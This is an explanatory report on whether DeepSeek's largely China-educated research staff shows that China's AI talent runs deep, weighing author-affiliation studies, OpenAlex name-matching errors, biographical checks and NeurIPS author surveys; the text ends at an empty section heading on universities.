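# Whether DeepSeek's homegrown researchers show that China's AI talent runs deep

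## What does DeepSeek's success have to do with China's talent?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. It builds large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes them for anyone to download. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and then co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. He set up DeepSeek in 2023 and paid for its research with the fund's profits.

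Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025. It had released V3, a general-purpose model, at the end of December, and on 20 January it released R1, which works through a problem at length before answering. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models, as Zhuang and Zhang reported in *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war*, and within a week DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT in the American download charts. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17 percent, wiping out about $600 billion in market value. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, called this the largest one-day loss by a company in US history. Two rounds of outside investment have now valued DeepSeek at more than 500 billion yuan, though it still has only a few hundred staff, according to Feng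 Yuchen (冯雨晨, 2026) in *DeepSeek无人创业*.

The early debate about DeepSeek was mostly about money and chips, including whether V3 had really cost just $6 million to train. (The figure covered only the final training run.) DeepSeek's staff became a separate subject of debate because they did not fit the common belief that China's best scientists left for America. There were grounds for that belief. Chinese research and development had long depended on scientists who trained abroad, mostly in the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Is DeepSeek a proof of concept?* In the late 2010s, most Chinese graduates who took AI doctorates at American universities were still in the United States five years later, according to studies cited in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* (2025). Chinese technology firms therefore competed to hire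 people who had returned from studying or working abroad. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also opened research offices in Silicon Valley, as Tan describes in *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*. DeepSeek seemed to have reached the front of the field without relying on foreign-trained staff or overseas offices.

### What Liang said about his staff

Much of that impression comes from a long interview Liang gave in July 2024, half a year before R1, to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. The newsletter ChinaTalk later translated it in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. The occasion for the interview was DeepSeek's V2, the model before V3, priced at roughly one-seventieth of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had remarked that DeepSeek must have hired some unfathomable geniuses, and the interviewer asked Liang who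 they were.

Liang answered that there were no wizards, and that his people were mostly fresh graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, and people who had graduated a few years earlier. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas, he said; "they are all local". He hired for passion and curiosity. His best example was a change to the "attention" mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words around it. A young researcher wanted to try an alternative design, so the company formed a team, and after some months they had a version that used 5 to 13 percent of the memory of the common one. This was original work on the basic architecture of language models, a kind of work that Chinese firms had mostly left to Americans.

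The interviewer also suggested to Liang that the top 50 people in the field might not be working for Chinese companies. "The top 50 experts might not be in China," he replied, adding that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself. He was claiming that bright, inexperienced people from Chinese universities can reach the frontier if someone organises them well, which is a more modest claim than the one others later built on his words. He did say that China's top talent is underestimated, because so little hard research is done there that people have no chance to notice it. But that is a founder's opinion, and he gave it while explaining why good people would want to join his company.

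His statement about V2 also needs care, because it is one man's account of one team and covers only returnees. Zegart and Johnston later traced DeepSeek's authors through publication records and found that about a quarter had an American affiliation at some point in their careers, which is hard to reconcile with an entirely local staff.

DeepSeek was selective about which fresh graduates it hired. Tan, a doctoral candidate at MIT who studies the politics of innovation, put its staff at about 150 in early 2025 and described its hiring as unusually narrow. The company was known to reject applicants whose medals in programming or mathematics competitions were not gold. A headhunter who had worked with DeepSeek told Chinese media that it wanted people with at most three to five years of experience. It offered recruits more than ByteDance paid and promised computing power for the best ideas, regardless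 of seniority.

### Four claims inside one

After R1, many commentators went from the staff of this company to the state of the country. An opinion piece in Chinese state media, Global Times' *DeepSeek demonstrates strengthen of China's homegrown innovation*, took DeepSeek's success as proof that Chinese universities now turn out first-class scientists. Western versions can be just as sweeping. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which adds the Chinese-founded AI company Manus as a second example, concludes that "China's frontier AI is being built by talent that never left the country." Anyone who argues this way is making at least four claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

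1. DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. Their degrees, their job histories and the institutions they list on papers can show whether this is so.
2. Many other researchers in China are as able. Evidence for this has to come from outside DeepSeek, from surveys of the whole field or from the work of other laboratories.
3. Several organisations can employ such people well. Here one would want to see other firms getting comparable results out of comparable staff.
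4. The supply will last. That depends on where today's students choose to study and work, so it takes data from several years.

The second claim is about talent depth, here meaning how many researchers a country has who can do frontier work, beyond those already employed by one leading firm. This number can't be inferred from the first claim.

DeepSeek's success sets a minimum for the number of able researchers in China, but it doesn't show how many more there are. Suppose a firm needs 150 strong researchers. It could hire them in a country that has 300 or in one that has 30,000. In the first country, a second such firm would need everyone who was left, while the second country could staff another 199. Someone who examined only the original firm would find the same CVs, papers and models in either country.

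Even if better data showed that everyone on DeepSeek's staff had spent a whole career in China (homegrown in the strict sense), that would strengthen only the first claim, not the second. DeepSeek's selective hiring doesn't show how deep the talent runs either. A firm may reject nearly everyone because thousands of excellent people apply or because very few applicants are any good, and telling which is true would require knowing how able the rejected candidates were and where they went next. Analysts studied DeepSeek's author lists because, of the seven Chinese startups the interviewer counted building large models in 2024, it was the one that had startled the markets. Since it was chosen for its success, it is a poor sample of those seven startups and even less representative of the country.

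DeepSeek's hiring is some evidence, though weak, that China's AI talent runs deep. The company was a latecomer with no name in AI, and it filled its ranks while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were hiring for the same kind of work. If China had only 300 suitable people, those firms would probably have employed most of them already. But DeepSeek could have hired the best people from a small pool. It looked for people at the very start of their careers, whom firms in search of famous returnees may have passed over, and it had good salaries and some 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips to attract them.

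The third and fourth claims can be false even where researchers are plentiful. In Vivian Wang's (2025) New York Times article *What DeepSeek's Success Tells Us About China's Ability to Nurture Talent*, Yiran Chen, a professor of engineering at Duke University, saw no big gap in AI education between the two countries. "But the constraint is really from other parts," he said. The obstacles Wang describes include a grinding corporate culture and the government's crackdown on technology companies after 2020, which led to layoffs and helped turn many top students towards the civil service. Liang had told Waves that China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital.

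### The main positions

Amy Zegart, a scholar of technology and national security at the Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, then a master's student at Stanford, have made the best-known case for alarm. They call DeepSeek "an early-warning indicator" that America's talent advantage is eroding. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace had never left China for study or work, and most of those who had spent time in the United States returned to China. Zegart is most troubled that the United States relies on foreign scientists far more than China does. In a conversation published by the Hoover Institution (2025), she compared talent to a supply chain and said this reliance makes the United States "asymmetrically vulnerable".

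This is still reasonable as a warning despite the staffing example, because a warning does not have to measure anything. But Johnston and Zegart make a bolder claim in a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, writing that China now produces frontier researchers who never pass through America "at an unprecedented scale". Data on who wrote one company's papers cannot establish the scale for all of China.

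*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. "The US AI industry is the biggest beneficiary of Chinese talent," Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). But he worries about the researchers who never come to the United States. On limited data, he and Zhuang think that a growing share of China's best researchers now stay home from the start.

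Sheehan's figures seem to contradict Zegart and Johnston, who describe Chinese researchers as merely passing through America. Most of the conflict comes from how each team chose its sample. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so those who settled in America for good were unlikely to appear in their data, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with people already in America. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for judging whether the United States keeps the Chinese researchers it attracts, but it cannot show how many able people China has at home.

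A third group regards DeepSeek as an exception. Tan calls it an outlier because it had no direct state support, answered to no outside investors, and avoided the 9am-to-9pm, six-day week for which Chinese technology firms are notorious. Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, speaking in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*, called the company "a unique example", citing its lack of commercial pressure, and advised people to pause before extrapolating from it. The economist George Magnus (2025), in *China's innovation paradox*, sees an island of excellence in an economy otherwise held back by its political institutions.

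On the whole, these three are not sceptics about Chinese talent. Tan writes that China "always had the indigenous capacity to push the frontier" in language models and only needed the right kind of organisation. He doubts that many other Chinese firms will manage to copy DeepSeek's organisation. Xu's reservation is about the company's freedom from commercial goals, and Magnus's is about the Chinese state. Much of the disagreement between "early warning" and "exception" is therefore not about the number of able researchers, and one could accept that China has tens of thousands of them and still agree with Tan.

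The effects of two American policies depend on how deep China's AI talent runs. The first is the control of chip exports. Liang said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips, never money, had been his problem. If China has far more able researchers than it can equip, chips are the scarce input and the controls restrict what it most lacks. If it has few such researchers, where each of them works matters much more. The second is visa rules. *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules* (General, 2026) describes a Homeland Security rule that, from September 2026, generally caps a foreign student's stay at four years and requires doctoral candidates who need longer to apply for permission. Each student put off by such rules is a real gain for China's laboratories if the country has few able researchers. If it has many, those laboratories will fill their posts anyway,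 and the loss will fall mainly on the American laboratories that have relied on Chinese recruits.

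## Where were the authors of DeepSeek's papers trained?

The claim that DeepSeek's researchers trained in China is the easiest of the four to check. DeepSeek has no public staff directory, but its papers list many authors, and anyone can look up the names. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in a database of publications, while others searched for biographies by hand. Both methods suggest that the team trained mostly in China. Their results for its leading members differ widely, though, and much of the difference probably comes from mistakes in the database.

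### The 2025 study

Zegart and Johnston began with five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and January 2025. The papers describe its first language model and four later ones: V2, a version of V2 for writing computer code, V3 and R1. They list 223 people in total. In February 2025 Zegart and Johnston looked these people up in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers in which software decides which publications belong to which author. They found profiles for 211, of which 201 contained at least one affiliation, the institution an author gives on a paper. They then put each person's affiliations in date order to reconstruct careers, such as a start in China, a spell in the United States and a return.

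Of the 201 authors, 111 (55 percent) had listed only Chinese institutions, and 197 (98 percent) had listed at least one Chinese institution. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a policy brief from the following month, gives the second figure as 89 percent, apparently by mistake. Forty-nine authors had an American institution in their records, 31 of them in a single year, nine over two to four years, and nine over five years or more.

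Some of these people had jobs outside research, though Zegart and Johnston call them all researchers. The V3 paper sorts its 197 authors by role: 148 in research and engineering, 30 in data annotation (preparing examples for the model to learn from), 17 in business and compliance, and two with mixed roles. By DeepSeek's own labels, then, about a quarter of V3's authors did no research, and where they studied has little bearing on whether China can train frontier researchers.

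The 31 people who appear on all five papers, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, are a better guide to who did the central work. Nearly all of them worked only in research and engineering. OpenAlex listed affiliations for 28 of them, and half of those 28 had a foreign affiliation. On this evidence, the core of the company was slightly less homegrown than its staff as a whole.

### Were they inexperienced?

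Liang had described a team of fresh graduates and doctoral students. Zegart and Johnston think the citation records contradict this. They compare DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people listed on the safety report OpenAI published with o1. The median Key Team member had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the median OpenAI author. OpenAI's average was far higher (4,403 against 1,554) because a few of its authors are extremely well cited.

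But this compares DeepSeek's 31 most central people with everyone on OpenAI's list. When everyone on both sides is included, DeepSeek's median is 249, lower than OpenAI's. The Key Team had also written four DeepSeek papers in 2024, and citations to those papers presumably count towards each member's total, so the figures partly measure the success they are supposed to explain. Someone who has just finished a doctorate in a busy laboratory could also have 501 citations. The comparison does show that many of DeepSeek's leading people had published before, which is compatible with what Liang said.

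In the same table, the median Key Team member had 51 publications, compared with 16 for the o1 authors. The higher figure should have raised doubts about the data, because by most accounts the Key Team members had only recently left university.

### The 2026 update

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution adds the papers on V3.2, from December 2025, and V4, from April 2026.

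| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Key Team members with only Chinese affiliations | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

The homegrown share fell slightly, but this is not evidence of a trend. Johnston and Zegart applied what they call "a stricter inclusion criterion" to the author lists, so the two columns count people differently. The share of authors without any affiliation data also rose, from 10 to 24 percent. Among contributors who had been abroad, 70 percent ended up in China, but this figure can't be used to estimate the national rate of return because of how the sample was chosen.

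The Key Team still has 31 members, and they should be the same 31 people, because anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. In 2025, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, but a year later only ten did. At least four people would have had to gain a foreign affiliation while still writing papers for DeepSeek. That is possible, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex's records of them changed.

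According to the update, the Key Team's median citation count rose "from roughly 700 to 1,200", but the 2025 study gives the earlier median as 501 in both its text and its table, and Zegart and Johnston repeated 501 in their policy brief. The rise was therefore about 70 percent or about 140 percent, depending on which starting figure is right. Johnston and Zegart attribute the increase partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 papers received. The discrepancy doesn't affect the findings on where the researchers trained.

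### What OpenAlex gets wrong

OpenAlex records the affiliations researchers list on their papers, not their degrees. Someone who took a master's degree in California but published nothing there would have no American affiliation in OpenAlex, and would count as homegrown if all their later papers came from Chinese institutions. Zegart and Johnston therefore go further than their data allow when they write that more than half of the authors "never left China for schooling or work". Their data show only that OpenAlex has no record of these people publishing from abroad. Counting people who studied abroad as homegrown makes the homegrown share look too high.

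Namesake errors mostly work in the opposite direction. If the software merges two people with the same name into one profile, a researcher who has never left China can be credited with a stranger's foreign career. Chinese names are especially prone to this. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 100 most common surnames cover about 87 percent of the population. International databases also usually spell names in the Latin alphabet, where 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". When She and colleagues converted the author names on 65,241 Chinese physics papers from characters to Latin letters, the number of distinct names fell from 81,177 to 68,601. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites an OpenAlex profile for one "Xiaohong Chen" with an implausible 19,030 publications.

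The appendix to the 2025 study gives good grounds to infer that OpenAlex mixed other people's papers into the records of DeepSeek's authors. The American institutions it lists include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer, a manufacturer of fuel cells and Zero to Three, a charity for infants and toddlers. The 49 authors with American ties had links to 65 institutions in 26 states. Zegart and Johnston suggest that this breadth gave DeepSeek's people wide exposure to American research. Mixing in the papers of unrelated doctors, chemists and engineers would also produce such a broad list.

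Some of the careers are hard to believe. Four authors appear never to have studied or worked in China, although all four had written a paper for DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. Peiyi Wang and Bingxuan Wang are among those who supposedly moved to the United States and stayed there, yet both belong to the Key Team, whose members co-wrote every DeepSeek paper.

The OpenAlex records for two other members of the Key Team conflict with what is known of their lives. They show Liang Wenfeng moving repeatedly between China and the United States, but his known career runs from Zhejiang University, where he took both his degrees, to his hedge fund and then to DeepSeek. Zhenda Xie, according to OpenAlex, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Optica, a scientific society for optics. Ryan Allen, who studies Chinese higher education, looked into DeepSeek's staff for his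 essay *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (Allen, 2025), and he describes Xie as educated entirely in China, with an internship at Microsoft Research Asia. Xie's OpenAlex profile probably includes the papers of a physicist with the same name.

How common such errors are is harder to say. OpenAlex acknowledges that its matching methods "aren't perfect".

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They described its precision, the share of papers in a profile that belong to that person, as "not high" in all three. In information technology and electronics, the field closest to DeepSeek's, the profiles included more than 90 percent of a scholar's papers, so wrongly included papers are a bigger problem there than missing ones. Zhao and Chen also found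 discrepancies in the publication year for 162 of the 463 papers they examined in detail, which is a problem for anyone who uses those years to reconstruct the order of a career.

Even a low error rate can distort the results substantially, because one misattributed paper from abroad is enough to make a homegrown researcher look internationally mobile. Suppose each paper in a profile has a one-in-fifty chance of belonging to a foreign namesake. A profile with 24 papers, the median for DeepSeek's authors, would then have a 38 percent chance of containing at least one such paper. Real errors tend to cluster in particular profiles, so the true figure at that error rate would be lower. Still, most of the American ties in the 2025 study lasted a single year, as would a tie created by one misattributed paper.

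Zegart and Johnston also collected their data at an unlucky time. Four months earlier, in October 2024, OpenAlex's founder, Jason Priem, warned users in *recent bugs in name disambiguation* (2024) of new matching errors that could spread from one profile to others, and promised a fix for January. The larger clean-up came in early 2026, when staff split about 3.2 million profiles that had wrongly merged different people, according to OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026), and even then they had not finished. That May, a user, Jason Augustyn, reported in *Significant errors in author information* (2026) a profile that combined a researcher on metal alloys with a biomedical one. The update may rest on better data than the original study, but the data still contained errors.

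Namesake errors would also distort the update's findings about the 80 authors with American ties. They are the most accomplished group in the data, with an average of 4,108 citations, and Johnston and Zegart conclude that they took American methods and credentials back to China. But a merged profile combines two people's citations as well as their affiliations, so some of these authors may look both American-trained and distinguished because part of the record belongs to someone else.

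### How far off could the share be?

The 2026 figure of 53.5 percent leaves out the 85 authors for whom OpenAlex had no affiliations. With them included, the homegrown share would be 41 percent (145 of 356) if all 85 had trained abroad and 65 percent (230 of 356) if all were homegrown. The true share is probably closer to 65 percent. In the 2025 study, the ten people whose profiles lacked affiliations had published only 4.4 papers on average, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior staff. DeepSeek recruits most of its junior staff from Chinese universities.

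Leaving those 85 aside, false matches may have lowered the homegrown share. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 126 had a foreign one. If a third of these, 42 people, had it only because they were confused with a namesake, the homegrown share would rise to 187 of 271, or 69 percent.

That a third of the foreign ties are errors is an assumption, but the 2025 data suggest it is plausible. OpenAlex placed 30 of the 201 authors at institutions outside China in 2025, which is a third of the 90 who had any foreign tie. All 30 had written for DeepSeek within about a year. Some may have gone abroad, for instance to start a doctorate after an internship, but it is hard to believe that most did. Correcting for these errors raises the share of authors trained only in China. Study abroad that led to no publications would lower it again, but OpenAlex data can't show how much of that there was.

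### What the biographies show

A biography avoids both problems because it lists degrees and normally describes one person, but someone has to find it. Allen chose the people whom DeepSeek's papers label core contributors or mark as having left the company. There were 31, coincidentally the same number as in the Key Team. He searched personal websites, LinkedIn and similar pages, and found where 22 of the people he had chosen studied.

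Only two of the 22 people Allen could trace had foreign degrees. Zizheng Pan earned his doctorate at Monash University in Australia, and Xingchao Liu at the University of Texas at Austin. Both had worked on a model that handles images as well as text, and its paper was not among the five that Zegart and Johnston used in 2025. Every core contributor to R1 whom Allen could trace had earned all their degrees in China. The Economist also checked R1's core contributors and found none with a foreign degree. Allen's sample is small and he could not trace nine people, but even if all nine had studied abroad, 20 of the 31 would still have been educated entirely in China.

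These results are hard to reconcile with the OpenAlex career records of Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao, all core contributors to R1. The 2025 study lists foreign affiliations for all four. Some of these may be real, because a student can spend months in a foreign laboratory without taking a degree there. Allen left one such visit, a team member's time as a visiting student at Stanford, out of his count. Zhu's link to Carnegie Mellon University and Shao's to the University of Michigan could be similar visits. Yang's listed posts at the British branch of Pharmaron, a company that does research for drug makers, and at a university in Sydney look more like those of someone else with the same name. Guo's link to Microsoft Research in Britain may be an internship at Microsoft Research Asia that the software assigned to the wrong country. Microsoft Research Asia has laboratories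 in China and close ties to DeepSeek's staff.

Almost all of R1's leading authors were homegrown, if that means holding only Chinese degrees. Some may not qualify under a stricter definition that requires having studied and worked only in China, but neither OpenAlex nor the biographies show how many.

Allen also looked up the professors and senior researchers who had supervised DeepSeek's people, expecting them to have trained in the West. Of the 13 he lists, eight had earned all their degrees in China. The other five had studied in the United States, Japan or Singapore, and two now teach at American universities. Four of the 13 had worked for Microsoft's research arm. A student who trained under those four in China counts as homegrown by either definition, even though an American company ran the laboratory.

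## Where do the world's top AI researchers study and work?

To gauge China's AI talent beyond DeepSeek, analysts have mostly studied who publishes at NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference with authors from universities and companies worldwide. A think tank surveyed authors from the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and a newspaper repeated the survey for 2025. In 2019, more than five times as many of these authors worked for American institutions as for Chinese ones. By 2025, slightly more worked for Chinese institutions than for American ones.

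### Three surveys of one conference

The method comes from *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), by MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, which works on US-China relations. NeurIPS rejects at least three-quarters of submissions in most years, so MacroPolo treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top 20 percent of the field and called them top-tier. For a sample of 675 of these researchers, its staff looked up where each had earned an undergraduate degree, gone to graduate school and found work.

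The counting rules affect the results. A researcher's country of origin is where they earned their undergraduate degree, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in California counts as American. Graduate students count as working at their universities. An employer's country is where it has its headquarters. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an earlier MacroPolo survey, counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution.

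The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) uses the same method. Its journalists drew 600 papers at random from the 2025 conference and traced the education of their almost 4,000 authors, partly with AI and partly by hand.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate degree from China | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Working for Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
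| Working for American institutions | 59% | 42% | about 32% |
| Share of the China-educated who are in China | about a third | 58% | 68% |

The 58 percent in the last row is The Economist's figure. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), the source for China's 47 percent, doesn't give this rate and mentions only that more Chinese researchers were working at home. But 58 percent fits the rest of the 2022 column. If everyone at a Chinese institution had been educated in China, the rate would have been 28 out of 47, or 60 percent.

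China's lead in 2025 is less certain than its rise. Co-authors often work in the same place, so 4,000 people from 600 papers are a weaker sample than 4,000 people picked separately, and a gap of five points could be chance. A newer study by the think tank Carnegie China makes that less likely. It puts 40.6 percent of top researchers in China in 2025 and 34.2 percent in the United States, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. But it also puts the American share for 2022 at 46.4 percent, compared with MacroPolo's 42 percent. Since the two studies differ by about four points for the same year, a lead of five or six points is not very reliable.

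### More training or fewer departures?

Between 2019 and 2025, China came to educate a larger share of the world's top researchers and to keep more of those it educated. The share of all authors who were educated in China rose from 29 to 51 percent, and the share of those who were working there rose from 34 to 68 percent. Multiplying the two rates for each year gives the share of all authors who were both educated in China and working there, which rose from about 10 percent to about 35 percent.

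The result would have been 17 percent if only the education share had risen, and 20 percent if only retention had risen. The two increases therefore contributed about equally, with retention contributing slightly more.

Both products fall just short of the share of authors at Chinese institutions, which was 11 percent in 2019 and 37 percent in 2025. The difference is roughly what China gained from people educated elsewhere. China still attracts few of them, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

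Retention has contributed more to China's gain since 2022 than it did before. China's share of top researchers' undergraduate degrees rose by 18 points in the three years to 2022 but by only four in the next three, a rise small enough to be sampling error. Retention rose by another ten points and, on these figures, accounts for about two-thirds of China's gain since 2022.

The early jump probably came from students already in computer science and related subjects, who moved into AI as jobs and research money appeared. A common explanation is instead that China opened more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes from 2018 onwards. Ruihan Huang, a lead author on the 2022 survey, pointed to this expansion in MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China's AI talent pool* (2024). But a student who entered a four-year programme in 2018 would have graduated in 2022, too late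 to account for many authors at that year's conference. Damien Ma, MacroPolo's managing director, also said that many of the programmes taught industrial applications, as WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* reported.

Researchers usually stay to work in the country where they attended graduate school. In the 2022 survey, 90 percent of those who went to graduate school in China stayed there to work, and 80 percent of those who went in America stayed there, according to MIT Technology Review. By 2025, about three-fifths of authors educated in China had continued their studies there.

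The pandemic may explain some of the rise in China's retention up to 2022, when travel between the two countries was difficult. Researchers elsewhere were also moving less. MacroPolo found that nearly all of India's top-tier researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. Still, China's retention kept rising after it reopened its borders in 2023, so closed borders can't be the whole explanation.

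The 68 percent who "stayed" in 2025 include people who left and came back. Of the Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 28 percent had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. Three-fifths of the China-educated had continued their studies in China, so at most two-fifths had gone abroad for a degree. Returnees therefore made up at most 11 percent of the China-educated (28 percent of two-fifths), and at least 57 of the 68 percentage points were people who never took a graduate degree outside China.

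Judged by their degrees, at least about five in six of the China-educated authors working in China were homegrown. That is close to the 20 in 22 among the leading DeepSeek researchers Allen traced. By 2025, a firm hiring at random from the NeurIPS authors working in China would have ended up with a mostly homegrown team like DeepSeek's.

### Did the people who left come back?

The best evidence on researchers who had already settled in America is still Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up of 100 people from MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors. Eighty-seven had stayed and ten had moved to Chinese institutions. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With only 100 people, the true share who moved to China could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent, still a small minority.

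Of those who left, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, studied at Tsinghua University and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and competes with DeepSeek. A country can gain a lot from a few such people even when most of their colleagues stay abroad.

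Such a low rate of return is compatible with Johnston and Zegart's finding that 70 percent of DeepSeek contributors who had been abroad ended up in China. If, for example, 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America, 900 stayed and 100 went home, DeepSeek might hire 20 of the 100. A study of DeepSeek's papers would then find 20 people with American training, all back in China. It would find the same 20 whether 90 or 9,000 others had stayed in America.

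The Economist's 28 percent has a milder version of this problem, because it covers only people who published at NeurIPS in 2025. It would exclude a Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined OpenAI and stopped publishing, but would probably include a classmate who became a professor in Beijing. It also covers people with degrees from countries other than America, and more recent graduates than the 2019 group. It can therefore be well above Sheehan and Zhuang's ten in 100 without contradicting them.

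The United States has lost ground mostly in attracting new researchers. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reports that the flow of AI researchers into the country has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, though more still arrive than leave, according to Fortune (2026). So far, this has had little visible effect on who works there. China-educated researchers made up 27 percent of the top-tier authors at American institutions in 2019, 38 percent in 2022 and roughly 35 percent in 2025, when their share was about the same as that of American-educated researchers. If the researchers already there stay, the drop in arrivals will take years to show in these figures.

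### The "Version 3.0" figures

Anyone who looks up MacroPolo's tracker may find very different numbers. When MacroPolo closed, its archive site carried a notice that no new work would appear there. A "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker* later appeared at the same address. It lists 72 percent of China-educated researchers as working in the United States and only 11 percent in China.

These figures contradict the three surveys and each other. Another page at that address, *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing — And Then Leaving* (2024), gives the 72 percent as a share of those who leave China, a different measure. It also puts China's retention in 2019 at 16 percent, while MacroPolo's own figure was 34 percent. Version 3.0 supposedly covers every author on some 9,000 papers from three conferences, yet it counts just 4,622 researchers, about one for every two papers.

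The numbers have spread anyway. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) repeats the 72 percent figure in a summary for policymakers. Without a credible account of where they came from, the numbers are no reason to doubt the rise in retention.

### How well do NeurIPS authors represent the field?

NeurIPS is a better guide to China's progress than to which country is ahead today. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, as The Economist points out, while America's best researchers increasingly work in company laboratories that keep their results secret. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tracked 150,000 computer scientists and documented a major shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. Researchers who stop publishing after such a move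 drop out of the surveys.

Assuming all of China's researchers publish, one American researcher who doesn't publish for every six who do would be enough to cancel China's lead. But restoring the American advantage of 2019 would take about five such researchers for every one at the conference, which is very hard to believe. Secrecy could therefore explain China's apparent lead in 2025, but not most of the change since 2019.

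Secrecy probably also makes China's retention look too high, because many of the missing researchers are Chinese. When Meta set up a "superintelligence" laboratory in 2025, half of its researchers were from China, according to a leaked list. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, a group that included marketing and design staff, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

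The conference has also grown. It accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, and KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that it accepted 5,290 in 2025. The acceptance rate barely changed, because submissions grew too. "Top 20 percent" therefore describes a paper's rank among that year's submissions, and an author who qualified in 2025 may be more or less able than one who qualified in 2019.

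NeurIPS grew so much that American research there roughly doubled even though its share nearly halved. Multiplying the number of papers by each country's share of authors suggests that American institutions rose from the equivalent of about 840 papers to 1,700, and Chinese ones from about 160 to almost 2,000.

Broader headcounts conflict on whether China or the United States has more AI researchers. The Economist, citing the data firm Digital Science, reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. The AI Index, as quoted by Fortune, says the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". To differ this much, the two counts must use very different definitions of an AI researcher.

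The NeurIPS figures allow a rough estimate of talent depth. At the rate found in The Economist's sample, the 5,290 papers of 2025 would list about 35,000 names, some 13,000 of them from Chinese institutions. Many people write more than one paper, so if each author appeared twice on average, there would be around 6,500 people at Chinese institutions. That is far more than the 300 in the earlier example of a country where DeepSeek and one rival could hire every researcher.

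Not all of them could do DeepSeek's work. Some are students who ran a few experiments for a professor's paper (Digital Science counts 47 percent of China's AI researchers as students), and others study problems far from language models. If one in ten were good enough, China would have about 650 such people, or four teams of 150, and if half were, it would have more than 20 teams. The surveys don't show what the share is, because they record where authors studied and work but not how capable they are.

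## Is the talent spread widely or held by a few universities and firms?

Thousands of people at Chinese institutions publish at NeurIPS, and China's promising graduates come from many universities. Far fewer people have already trained a leading language model, and they work for a small group of firms that keep hiring from each other. A new rival to DeepSeek would have to poach them, so it could still struggle to staff a team.

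### Universities

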